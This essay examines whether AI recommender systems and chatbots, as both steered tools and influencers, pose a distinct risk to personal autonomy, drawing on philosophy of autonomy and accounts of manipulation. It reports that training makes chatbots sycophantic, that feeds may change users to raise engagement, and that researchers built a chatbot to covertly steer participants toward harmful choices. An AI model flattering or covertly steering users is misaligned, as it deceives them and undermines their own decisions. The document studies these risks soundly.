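# AI as Puppet and Puppet Master: Is Influence over Attention and Identity a Distinct Risk to Autonomy?

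## What does it mean to call an AI system both puppet and puppet master?

Recommender systems (the software that ranks videos, posts or products for each user) and conversational assistants such as ChatGPT take direction from their users. They also influence what those users notice, what they come to believe or want, and the words they use to describe themselves. This two-way influence bears on personal autonomy, which means acting on beliefs, values and choices that are one's own and that one can examine and revise. Deception, advertising, addiction and dependence can all damage autonomy, and all four existed before AI. It is less clear whether a system that takes direction from a person while also influencing them does some further damage.

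Calling an AI system both puppet and puppet master means that people influence it and it influences them. It resembles a puppet because users steer it with prompts, clicks and ratings, and the company that owns it sets its objective, the quantity that engineers build the software to increase. It resembles a puppet master because it selects what a user sees and, in conversation, supplies words that the user may later think with. Neither comparison requires the software to have a mind or a plan.

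### Where the image occurs

No one person invented the image of AI as both puppet and puppet master, and most writers use only one of the two metaphors. *Between Puppet and Actor* (2025) borrows the puppeteer Bil Baird's definition of a puppet, "an inanimate figure made to move by human effort before an audience", and applies it to chatbots that play a character, which a user can set up with a few lines of description. The definition fits these chatbots only loosely, so the paper offers "actor" as a second metaphor. A user absorbed in a chatbot's performance can forget the people whose choices shaped it, much as a theatre audience forgets the director.

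In Majuscule's *Machine Marionettes*, the writer Kat Mustatea calls algorithms puppets to settle who is to blame for them. She argues that software, like a puppet's strings, lets people act from a great distance, so people keep control and remain responsible for harm. Her argument is stronger on responsibility than on control. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* points out that machine-learning systems often work in ways their makers never intended. A company can therefore choose a system's objective without choosing, or even knowing, how the system will influence people.

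The other half of the image appears in research on chatbots with concealed aims. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) introduces a classification of manipulative tactics and hidden incentives, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses it to build a manipulative chatbot for an experiment. The researchers instructed a Google model to steer each participant towards something harmful without revealing an agenda. For example, it might push a person who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. The chatbot is both puppet and puppet master, since it follows the researchers' instructions and tries to steer the participant. A chatbot with a secret agenda deceives its user, and we can object to that without a new concept, but cases without a secret agenda are harder.

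Lior Zalmanson, a professor at Tel Aviv University who studies algorithmic culture, describes both roles, though not in terms of puppets. Zalmanson (2025) writes that people who use AI assistants enjoy a fantasy of commanding perfect digital servants while they unknowingly cede control over their choices and relationships to the companies, and sometimes governments, that shape the tools. The short essay makes a forecast without data, but it raises the worry that feeling in command may itself help the influence along.

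Users have also compared intelligent technologies to a puppet master. One user's comparison gave the title to *It's like a puppet master* (Sankaran and Markopoulos, 2021), a study of how people perceive their own autonomy when they use these technologies. According to *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on AI and the self, participants complained that very fine personalisation put them in boxes, and that choices that looked open seemed subtly decided in advance.

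This is evidence about how the systems feel to use. The review separates material autonomy, meaning real authority over a decision and the practical ability to exercise it, from perceived autonomy, the sense of being free. The two can come apart in both directions. A user who suspects hidden strings may be choosing quite freely, and a user whom a system steers smoothly may notice nothing. (People in romantic relationships with chatbots generally describe themselves as the ones in charge, as *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) found, though some of them doubt it.)

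People also don't see a puppet master in every application. In *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed 328 people videos of someone using eight fictional applications and asked how far each one left that user in control. On a scale from 1 to 5, scores ranged from 3.32 for a social media feed to 3.88 for a fitness coach, so even the lowest was above the midpoint. Explaining why the software made a suggestion had no reliable effect overall, although it raised the score of a car navigation system by about half a point. Because the participants only briefly watched a stranger use a mock-up, their ratings are a poor guide to how months of using a real feed would affect them.

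The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the most alarming case for AI as puppet master in a 2023 essay for The Atlantic about "counterfeit people", AI systems that can pass for human beings online. He called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*) and wanted a law against creating them. As quoted in *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), he argued that powerful people, corporations and governments use these systems to control the public's attention. The systems distract and confuse people and exploit their fears, he argued, which leads people to acquiesce in their own subjugation. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, in *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), called the essay alarmist.

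Dennett's argument combines two dangers that can occur separately: impersonation, which is a kind of deception, and control over attention. Control over attention does not require impersonation. A video feed is not presented as a person, and someone can know that her assistant is software and still let it guide her. The ban Dennett proposed would address impersonation but not control over attention.

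### How a feed and a chatbot work

A recommender system chooses from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. It collects signals about each user, such as her location, the time of day, what she watched before and any ratings she gave. A statistical model uses these signals to estimate how likely she is to respond to each candidate item, and the software puts the likeliest at the top. The response is a click in the example from AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020), but it can also be viewing time or a reply, and such responses are usually called engagement. Whatever she does next becomes new data, so tomorrow's ranking depends partly on what today's ranking led her to do. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) describes such a system as one whose reward depends on the user's actions. The system can therefore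 increase its reward either by predicting her better or by changing her into someone who clicks more. The technology ethicist Tristan Harris warned of the second possibility in *The End Game of AI* (2017), where he described algorithms that improve with every click and might come to alter people's thoughts as well as anticipate them.

A chatbot, which composes its own sentences, is trained in several stages. Engineers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. People then compare alternative answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. Engineers use those judgments to train a second model, the preference model, to score answers roughly as the raters would, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. (Companies also use other signals, such as scores from AI models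 and automatic checks on mathematics and code.) If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, agreement earns a higher score and the chatbot produces more of it, even if no rater asks for flattery. This tendency is known as sycophancy. *The Hammer Shapes the Mind* (2025) recounts how OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 after users complained that it praised them whatever they wrote.

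So when a user gives a chatbot an order, her prompt decides the subject of the reply, but ratings from many strangers have already done much to determine its manner, including how readily it will side with her.

### A decision about a job

Suppose a woman has come to dislike her secure job. For some months she asks an assistant whether to leave, while her video feed fills with stories of people who resigned. The influence changes direction several times.

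1. One evening she types that she is exhausted and wonders about quitting. She moves the assistant here: her wording fixes the topic and much of the tone of the reply.
2. The assistant answers that she may have "outgrown" her role. She had not thought of it that way. A week later she uses the word to her sister, and then in her next prompt, where it shapes the assistant's reply in turn.
3. She gives a thumbs-up to the answers that comfort her. This does not alter the assistant that night. The company may pool her ratings with other people's to train a later version, so she has a tiny influence on an assistant that someone else will use.
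4. She searches for a video about burnout and watches a resignation story to the end. The search was her doing. The next four stories are the feed's, because its owner has set it to increase viewing time and she has just shown what she will watch.
5. She tells the assistant that everyone seems to be leaving their jobs. The two systems exchange no data. She carries the feed's selection into the conversation herself, and the assistant takes it as a premise.
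6. In the fourth month she asks for a resignation letter and the assistant writes one. On the face of it, this is a person giving an order to a machine.

Users can feel the shift in control at the fourth step. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021), participants reported that search and playlists mostly made them feel more in control, while recommendations, advertisements and autoplay mostly made them feel less in control. The second step is much harder to feel because a word that fits does not seem to come from outside.

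Engineers can describe this more plainly with a thermostat than with a puppet's strings. A thermostat measures the temperature of a house, compares it with the setting on the dial, and adjusts the heating until the two match. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) puts a person in the place of the house. It imagines smart glasses that track where the wearer looks while an AI system changes what she sees and hears until she pays attention to the thing it is promoting. The scenario is speculative and simpler than the woman's situation, because somebody else sets the system's goal. The woman helps set the goal herself, alongside the companies that own the feed and the assistant, and she is also the person being influenced.

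If anything went wrong for her, *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) suggests that it was in whether the decision was really her own. Framing, the order in which options appear, and gentle repetition can make a course of action feel like the user's own choice, so her agreement at every step proves little. The paper would instead consider whether she had real alternatives, whether her reasons were hers, and whether she could have disagreed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises a similar worry that, over a longer period, subtle shifts in behaviour could leave users with less control over the course of their lives. Both works describe a possible harm but don't establish how often it happens.

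But the job may have been bad and the woman already moving toward leaving, with the feed and the assistant only responding to a change she was making by herself. The records would look much the same in either case, with a growing interest in resignation followed by a resignation. Telling the two apart requires knowing what she would have done without the systems, which her own history cannot show. An experiment that compares many similar people, with and without the influence, can at least estimate its average effect.

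### Three senses of "distinct"

Suppose that the influence was real. People who ask whether it is a distinct risk may still be asking different things.

A risk is distinct in kind if it involves a different wrong. One way to test for this is to remove the familiar wrongs from the woman's case, so that the assistant told her nothing false, no advertiser paid for the resignation stories, and she spent an hour a week on the two systems together and could have stopped at any time. If something was still wrong with how she reached her decision, then deception, advertising, addiction and dependence do not cover it. A sceptic will reply that what remains is ordinary life, since sisters and colleagues also give people words to use and nobody calls that a wrong.

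A risk is distinct in mechanism if it causes an old wrong in a new way. On this view, the woman may have suffered ordinary manipulation, but it was new in that her own prompts and clicks supplied the material for it, while giving the orders kept her confident that she was in charge. The sceptic can reply here too that the mechanism is old, since a courtier who flatters a king also steers him while taking his orders.

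The weakest claim is that the risk differs only in degree. On this view, AI systems influence attention and identity as courtiers and magazines always have, but they do it more strongly or to far more people. A courtier had one king to influence, while ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, according to *The Hidden Puppet Master*, and is available to each of them at any hour. Slight influence on that scale could matter even if no single user had much reason to complain.

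A risk could be new in mechanism and degree without being a new kind of risk. If only the scale is new, stricter enforcement of existing rules on deception and advertising might be enough. But if the wrong itself is new, even perfect enforcement of those rules could miss the woman's case, where nobody lied to her or sold her anything.

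## What is personal autonomy, and how can it be lost without force?

Nobody forced the woman to resign, so if she lost some autonomy, the loss must lie in how she came to want to leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, freedom concerns the ability to act, while autonomy concerns whether the desires that move someone to act are independent and authentic. A locked door takes away freedom. Hypnosis and subliminal messages change what a person prefers to do without stopping them from doing anything, as the philosopher John Christman noted in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991).

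A person can be autonomous overall but unable to control one activity, like the addicted smokers described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The same entry distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, from an ideal condition in which a person is as authentic as possible and free of manipulative influence. The woman keeps her basic autonomy, but one of her decisions may not be her own, and philosophers disagree about what would make it hers.

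### Wanting what one wants

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their desires. Someone can want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for a person's wish that a particular desire move them to act. He described three drug addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain, but acts on the craving instead. The "wanton" has no preference about which desire he acts on. The willing addict is glad of his craving and, according to the online summary *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever was necessary to get it back if it faded.

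Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his idea also became the core of a theory of autonomy that Gerald Dworkin developed during the 1970s. On this hierarchical view, a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. This explains how someone can lose a struggle with himself. An unwilling addict's craving is nobody else's, but giving in to it is still a defeat for him because he rejects it.

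One problem with this view is that strict versions count the willing addict as self-governing even if he could not resist the drug, and however he came to approve of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002). The view also faces a regress, because if a craving needs his approval to be his own, that approval seems to need further approval. Frankfurt first replied that a "decisive commitment" ends the series. Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he held that it is enough for a person to be satisfied with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance towards them. But she may stop feeling restless either because she has thought a matter through or because soothing words have persuaded her not to think about it.

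### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele set out a well-known test of the hierarchical view in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has considered over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Persuasion fails, so he secretly hires psychologists to find out which values drive Ann, and brainwashers to install those values in Beth and erase any competing ones. Afterwards Beth is devoted to her work, and when she reflects on her new life, she approves of it just as Ann approves of hers.

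On Frankfurt's view, Beth is as autonomous as Ann. His test concerns only how a person's desires fit together now, and the brainwashers have made Beth's fit together as Ann's do. He accepted the same kind of result about moral responsibility. In a passage that Mele quotes in *Moral Responsibility* (2025), Frankfurt says that if someone is wholeheartedly behind what he does, "it really does not matter how he got that way".

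The present Beth does have some authority over her life. Suppose the plot becomes known and a doctor offers to restore her old values. She would refuse, for the reasons Ann would give, and treating her against her will would look like a second assault. Still, the dean seems to have taken something from her, and Frankfurt's test cannot identify what it was.

Requiring her desires to fit together more thoroughly doesn't help. Christman considered theories on which a person is autonomous if her desires fit her character or plan of life, and objected that a manipulator could arrange that too, since an entire life "can be 'coherently' manipulated". Dworkin had already seen the difficulty. His early account required "procedural independence" as well as endorsement, meaning that the endorsement must not result from influences that subvert a person's powers of reflection. On this account Beth doesn't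 count as autonomous, but most of the problem remains, because we still need a way to tell subverting someone's reflection from informing it.

### The history of a desire

Christman proposed to settle the matter by looking at how a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions, which come to this:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
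2. Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Minimal rationality requires only that a person's beliefs don't plainly contradict each other. Beth fails the first condition. She could not attend to the procedure because the dean kept it secret, and she valued other things above philosophy beforehand and would have resisted if she had known. The second condition covers a case in which the dean's brainwashers begin by removing her inclination to object.

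Christman argued that whether a way of forming desires undermines autonomy depends largely on the person concerned, because someone could autonomously wish to form her desires in any way a theorist might rule out. A man who pays a hypnotist to make him dislike cigarettes is still governing himself, though by unusual means. By the same reasoning, someone who deliberately sets up an AI assistant to make her braver has not lost autonomy when it works.

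Mele's own condition is narrower and concerns moral responsibility. He imagines a person who worked hard to become exceptionally kind, is given a killer's values overnight, and acts on them the next morning. On his account, she is not responsible for the act. She was responsible for her long-standing values, which ruled out even wanting to do it. Manipulation she never consented to suddenly and radically replaced those values, leaving nothing of them that could lead her to act otherwise.

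Mele's condition rules out one kind of past but does not require any other kind. He explains why with the example of Athena, a being who magically comes into existence with beliefs and values, any of which she can shed. If such a being is possible, she could hold her values autonomously without having a history.

*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes a family of views that explain what went wrong for Beth by saying that her new values bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life. A rival explanation points to the manipulator's control over her. It runs into trouble when a natural force, such as a bolt of lightning, makes the same changes to her brain, because then there is no manipulator. The choice between these explanations matters for recommender systems, which can change users in ways their engineers never intended. If bypassing is the problem,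 it can occur without a manipulator.

### Nobody chooses where their values come from

Ann didn't invent her values either. Perhaps a demanding parent made her industrious before she was old enough to judge whether she should be. Griffin Klemick sets out a general argument on this point by the philosopher Galen Strawson. Strawson argues that people do what they do because of the way they are, so to be ultimately responsible for their actions, they would have to be ultimately responsible for at least some mental aspects of the way they are, and nobody can be. If a lack of ultimate control rules out autonomy, Ann is no more autonomous than Beth, and the causes of Beth's values are just easier to see. Some philosophers, called incompatibilists, accept this and hold that people don't govern themselves if events outside their control fully determine their motives.

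Christman agreed that no person is self-made but denied that autonomy requires it. Ann may have no objection when she learns what her parent did, while the earlier Beth would certainly have objected to what the dean did. That difference is real even though neither woman created herself, but it doesn't give a sharp line. Upbringing shapes the standards by which people judge their upbringing, so a thoroughly indoctrinated person may approve of her indoctrination. Christman's second condition rules out her approval only if somebody can say which influences inhibit reflection.

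One proposal counts an influence as damaging if it leaves a person less able to respond to reasons. This works well for indoctrination that punishes doubt but badly for Beth, whose mind now matches Ann's in the relevant respects. If Ann would cut her hours on noticing that they were ruining her health, so would Beth. Only the process that changed Beth ignored her reasons, and objecting to that process means appealing to her history again.

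If autonomy depends on how a person came to hold her values, it is unclear whether her earlier or later self should judge the process. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines a man who is firmly opposed to adopting a child until the government wears him down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He adopts, comes to love the child, and approves of the government's methods when he learns of them. The methods therefore pass a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for "nudges" (small changes in how choices appear), which is whether the people affected are glad of the influence afterwards. Yet the methods look incompatible with autonomy. His earlier self would have objected to them, but the earlier self is no better as a general judge, because many willing parents come to hold values they would not have endorsed before they had children, without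 anyone manipulating them. Pettigrew offers no solution. On Christman's conditions, too, whether someone counts as autonomous may depend on whether she learns about the process before or after it has changed her.

### Enough options, and nobody else's will

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz focused less on single desires than on whether a person is the author of her life. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists his three conditions for autonomy as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence.

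Two of Raz's characters show why the number of choices is a poor measure of adequate options. A man trapped in a pit has enough food to survive and can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. He has many choices, but they are all trivial. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly. All her choices have enormous consequences, and she can never think about anything except staying alive.

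Independence, for Raz, means freedom from coercion and manipulation. Coercion takes away a person's options, whereas manipulation leaves them in place but corrupts how the person reaches decisions or forms preferences. What counts as corrupting is disputed. Beth has the abilities and the options, so on Raz's view she has lost only her independence.

Raz also held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue good things, a claim that *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* rejects as too strong. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues against Raz that some people need access to morally bad options to have an adequate range. Wall also argues that surroundings that support autonomy have a conservative side, because people can plan a life only among options that stay recognisable for a while. Wall sees this as in tension with eagerly embracing new technology.

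### Other people, and preferences that fit the cage

Feminist philosophers have worked on cases that, unlike Ann and Beth's, have no villain and no single secret procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves cities for his job and, when she forms interests of her own, counts them as less important than his. She is wholehearted about this, so she is autonomous by Frankfurt's test.

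Her case is close to what philosophers call an adaptive preference. Jon Elster's example was the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides he never wanted them. Elster thought the fox changes his mind unconsciously, to avoid the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, and not because he has learned that the grapes are sour. Stoljar and Mackenzie, in *Relational autonomy in feminist bioethics*, apply the term to preferences that people adapt to oppressive social circumstances. Martha Nussbaum described Vasanti, a poor woman in India who thought her husband's violence was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot.

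Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected many of the responses in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). On relational views, a person's social relationships bear on whether she governs herself. Some versions make only a causal claim: parents, teachers and friends help a person develop the capacity for autonomy, and bad relationships can stunt it. Other versions are constitutive, meaning that certain social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana argues that a person in slavery lacks autonomy whatever she thinks of her situation, because she has no actual power over the direction of her life.

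Theories of autonomy also disagree about whether the content of a person's preferences and attitudes matters. On procedural theories, any preference that comes out of critical reflection can be autonomous, while on strong substantive theories a preference for servility never can. Weaker substantive theories require certain attitudes towards oneself. An essay in The Philosopher gives the example of self-esteem, or seeing oneself as equal to others. This requirement could explain what the Deferential Wife lacks without ruling out any particular way of life.

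Other feminists object to writing social conditions into the definition of autonomy. Marilyn Friedman suggests that a woman who stays with an abusive husband may have reflected critically on the alternatives and rejected them. Uma Narayan warns against treating women who accept restrictive customs as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". Khader (2020) argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* that constitutive theories lead to perverse conclusions when autonomy is used to limit paternalism. If oppressed women lack autonomy by definition, a rule that protects autonomous choices from interference protects them least. Claiming that an app has captured its users' values carries the same risk, because it makes it easy to ignore what they say.

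### Authenticity, agency and competence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines autonomy as self-rule, the effective ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to govern one's actions accordingly. Its parts include authenticity, which means that values and motives are genuinely one's own "rather than the result of manipulation or deception", and agency, which is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both.

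The division draws on several of the philosophers' concerns. Raz's mental abilities belong to competence and his options to agency. Frankfurt and Christman disagree about authenticity, and the definition is closer to Christman's view, because whether manipulation produced a value depends on how the person came to hold it. Beth could have full competence and agency and still lack authenticity.

Several of the measurements that Bengio and colleagues report concern competence, and they don't show whether anyone's values have stopped being their own. In one study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began using AI support. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people on an AI-assisted labelling task, participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A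 study of 666 people linked heavier use of AI tools to lower scores on a critical-thinking questionnaire, but the participants assessed themselves, and the link may exist because people who dislike effortful thinking use AI more.

Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people's dealings with AI. They add that outside researchers have little access to records of real conversations and that few studies follow users for long, so it is hard to tell a temporary adjustment from a lasting change. They call the effects on society as a whole "highly speculative".

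*How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers from 32 years of research on how people use computers. Few papers defined autonomy or agency, and many used the words interchangeably. The words variously referred to the momentary feeling of having caused something to happen, a person's material influence over a situation, or the sense that outcomes match one's values. Two experiments can therefore both report an effect on autonomy while measuring different things.

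### The resignation, account by account

Suppose that when the woman asks for her resignation letter, she wants to leave, is glad that she wants to, and has no desire to stay. By Frankfurt's test the decision is hers, whatever the feed and the assistant did. Her viewing might fail the same test. If she meant to go to bed at eleven but was still watching resignation stories at one, wishing she could stop, the viewing was less her own than the resignation.

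Under Christman's test, whether the decision is hers depends on how she would have reacted if someone had explained to her in the first month that the assistant's training rewarded answers people like, and that the stories kept coming because she had finished one. If she would have shrugged, as people do when they realise a friend's remark set them thinking, the decision is hers, unless months of agreeable answers had already dulled her readiness to question them. If she would have felt steered and pulled back, it is not hers, even though she is content now.

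Mele's condition does not apply to her. He designed it for sudden and radical reversals, but she already disliked the job, and the change took months. The condition would also not cover a system that changed someone in small steps, however large the total change. But it describes only one way of losing responsibility, so this doesn't show that gradual influence is harmless.

Applying Raz's conditions means looking at her savings and the other work open to her. The feed kept one option in front of her but removed none of the others, which were still available in the ordinary sense even if she never thought about them. So a complaint against the feed would probably have to concern her independence, and would depend on whether the feed's influence counts as manipulation.

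A relational theorist would ask how months of consulting the assistant affected her trust in her own judgment. She may have used it to rehearse an argument that she then had with her manager, and become more confident. Or she may have become unable to trust a conclusion until the assistant confirmed it. In that case she lost some trust in her own judgment, even if resigning was wise.

The accounts differ more clearly if the influence pushes her to stay. Imagine that the assistant calms her every evening and the feed fills with cheerful videos about gratitude at work, until she no longer wants to leave a job that is bad for her. She feels no restlessness, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Elster would suspect sour grapes if she stopped wanting to leave because leaving had come to seem impossible. Christman's verdict would again depend on what she would have said about the process if she had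 seen it. This version would also be much harder to detect, because she does not resign, which might have prompted her or others to look into how she made up her mind.

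## When does influence become manipulation, and can a machine manipulate?

Raz's independence condition rules out manipulation, so anyone complaining about the woman's feed or assistant needs an account of manipulation. The dean's treatment of Beth is an extreme case, which philosophers call global manipulation because it replaces most of a person's values at once. Ordinary manipulation is much milder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) introduces it with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to convince her with reasons. He might charm her, exaggerate, nag, sulk, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his.

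Manipulation is closely related to several other kinds of influence. Rational persuasion offers someone reasons that she can assess. Coercion restricts her options until only one is reasonable. Deception deliberately causes her to believe something false. Many writers treat deception as one kind of manipulation, but manipulation can also use the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling him about real, recent crashes.

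Nudges, which leave every option open, are harder to classify. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because they help people think. They are more suspicious of a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, because the placement influences customers without their awareness. Defenders of nudging reply that some food has to go at eye level. In response, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the train just as the doors close. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse what he did. Likewise, a feed has to put its videos in some order, but the order it uses can still be manipulative.

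### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware by trying to understand what was affecting her. The weakness may be a bias that most people share, or something particular to her, such as loneliness or debt. They give the example of a psychiatrist who advertises only to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they are likely to feel worst.

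This account explains why people who discover that someone has manipulated them feel like "puppets, strung along by a puppet master". It also fits digital services well, because they gather detailed records of people's weaknesses and adjust to each user in real time, and regular users stop noticing them. Researchers who test chatbots still use versions of the account. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see.

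But some manipulation is open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin about two employees competing for a promotion, one of whom is a recovering alcoholic. The other makes no secret of the purpose and drinks in front of this rival, offers drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk. The rival gives in after a stressful event, then misses work and loses the promotion. This looks like manipulation, even though it took away none of the rival's options. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to tempt or guilt-trip others openly have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. That may be true of many guilt trips, but the employee who offered the drinks never tried to hide anything.

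Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, a car buyer can make it vanish by seeing through the salesman's appeal to his pride. Whether the salesman acted manipulatively should depend on the salesman. The objection matters in practice because, if awareness is enough to end manipulation, companies could leave their products alone and tell the public to be more alert. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who knows exactly why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She begins to doubt her plan not to have children anyway. (Her case is weaker than the alcoholic's, since a thirtieth birthday can raise such doubts by itself.)

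### Faulty states of mind

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, as when Shakespeare's Iago makes Othello jealous without cause. Attention falls short if a person gives too much of it to something that matters less for her decision.

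This account is useful for analyzing feeds because it includes a standard for attention. Every resignation story the woman watched could have been true, and the feed could still have distorted her thinking if she spent her evenings thinking about strangers' jobs and hardly considered her savings.

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation depends on the manipulator's own standards. Noggle holds that manipulators try to produce mental states that they themselves regard as faulty, which is why *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls his account influencer-centred. A rival account requires the state to actually be faulty, whatever the manipulator thinks. Only the rival account could easily apply to a recommender system, because such a system has no opinion about which beliefs are faulty.

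Nagging is a good counterexample to both versions. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times a day tells her parents nothing false, and their irritation is appropriate. Noggle's more recent answer, from 2025, is that such pressure gets people to act against their better judgment, and that doing so is also a mistake. But parents who buy the phone may have correctly judged that ending the nagging is worth the money.

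### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk defines manipulation by how the manipulator chooses a method. Someone acts manipulatively if two conditions hold:

1. He aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. He disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The employee who tempts the alcoholic and the nagging teenager both meet the two conditions. A parent who tricks a child into eating vegetables may meet them too, since the parent cares whether the child has good reasons to eat vegetables but not whether the trick reveals those reasons. The definition also covers the politician in another of Gorin's cases, who gives voters sound arguments only because she expects sound arguments to win. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk renamed the idea "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness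 and many manipulators work hard at it.

Klenk's definition covers too much. A man who wears a suit to a job interview wants to make a good impression and may not care whether the suit gives anyone a reason to hire him. If he doesn't care, he is manipulating the interviewer by this definition. Klenk accepts that much buying and selling will count too, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. That reply is consistent, but we then need a second theory to explain why tempting the alcoholic is wrong and wearing the suit is not. Many people wanted a definition of manipulation in order to make that distinction.

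### Intent in people and machines

People can manipulate others without a conscious plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem designed to make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron suggests that it is enough for a manipulator to want someone to do something and be reckless about how to get them to do it.

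A definition of manipulation that ignores intent altogether is too broad. A Cardiff University essay on manipulative machines describes a case in which another person triggers Daniel's sudden desire to get drunk and relive an old relationship. The effect bypasses his reasoning, but the other person hasn't manipulated him.

Opinions on whether software can manipulate people range widely. According to *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026), language models have no interests or social goals, so they cannot flatter anyone, though the people who design and sell them can. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) instead derives a system's intention from its designer's, but concedes that this becomes complicated when the system acts independently. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, avoid the question of intention by defining AI persuasion as any process in which an AI system alters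 its users' beliefs. That definition is much broader than manipulation, since it would include an accurate weather forecast.

Carroll and colleagues analyze manipulation along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by diagramming causes and effects. If a path runs from the system's actions, through the user's beliefs or moods, to its reward, the system has an incentive to change those beliefs or moods. It may still not act on that incentive, perhaps because it had too little data or training.

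The second dimension, intent, separates systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that influence someone by chance. A system has intent, in this sense, if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A system can meet this definition whether or not it has a mind, and meeting it doesn't excuse the designers.

One of the stricter definitions that Carroll and colleagues discuss requires that the system could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Foresight is hard to establish in a language model because its predictions cannot be read directly. Another approach is to change the situation so that the system's usual behaviour no longer influences the user. If the system then finds another way to keep its influence, the original influence was probably not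 accidental.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Researchers can't just ask her whether an app steered her, because the question may prompt her to say yes. It is also unclear what she has to be unaware of, since she might know that a feed ranks videos without knowing how.

Systems are often built to influence people. Software that chooses mathematics exercises, for example, would be useless if it didn't change what students believe. To judge whether a system's influence is harmful, someone has to estimate how the person would have changed without it and then decide whether the difference is bad for her.

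Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition of manipulation, but they think it probably has to be covert. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't. The example of the recovering alcoholic is a problem for this argument, because the rival knew about the temptation and never accepted it, but still had a choice.

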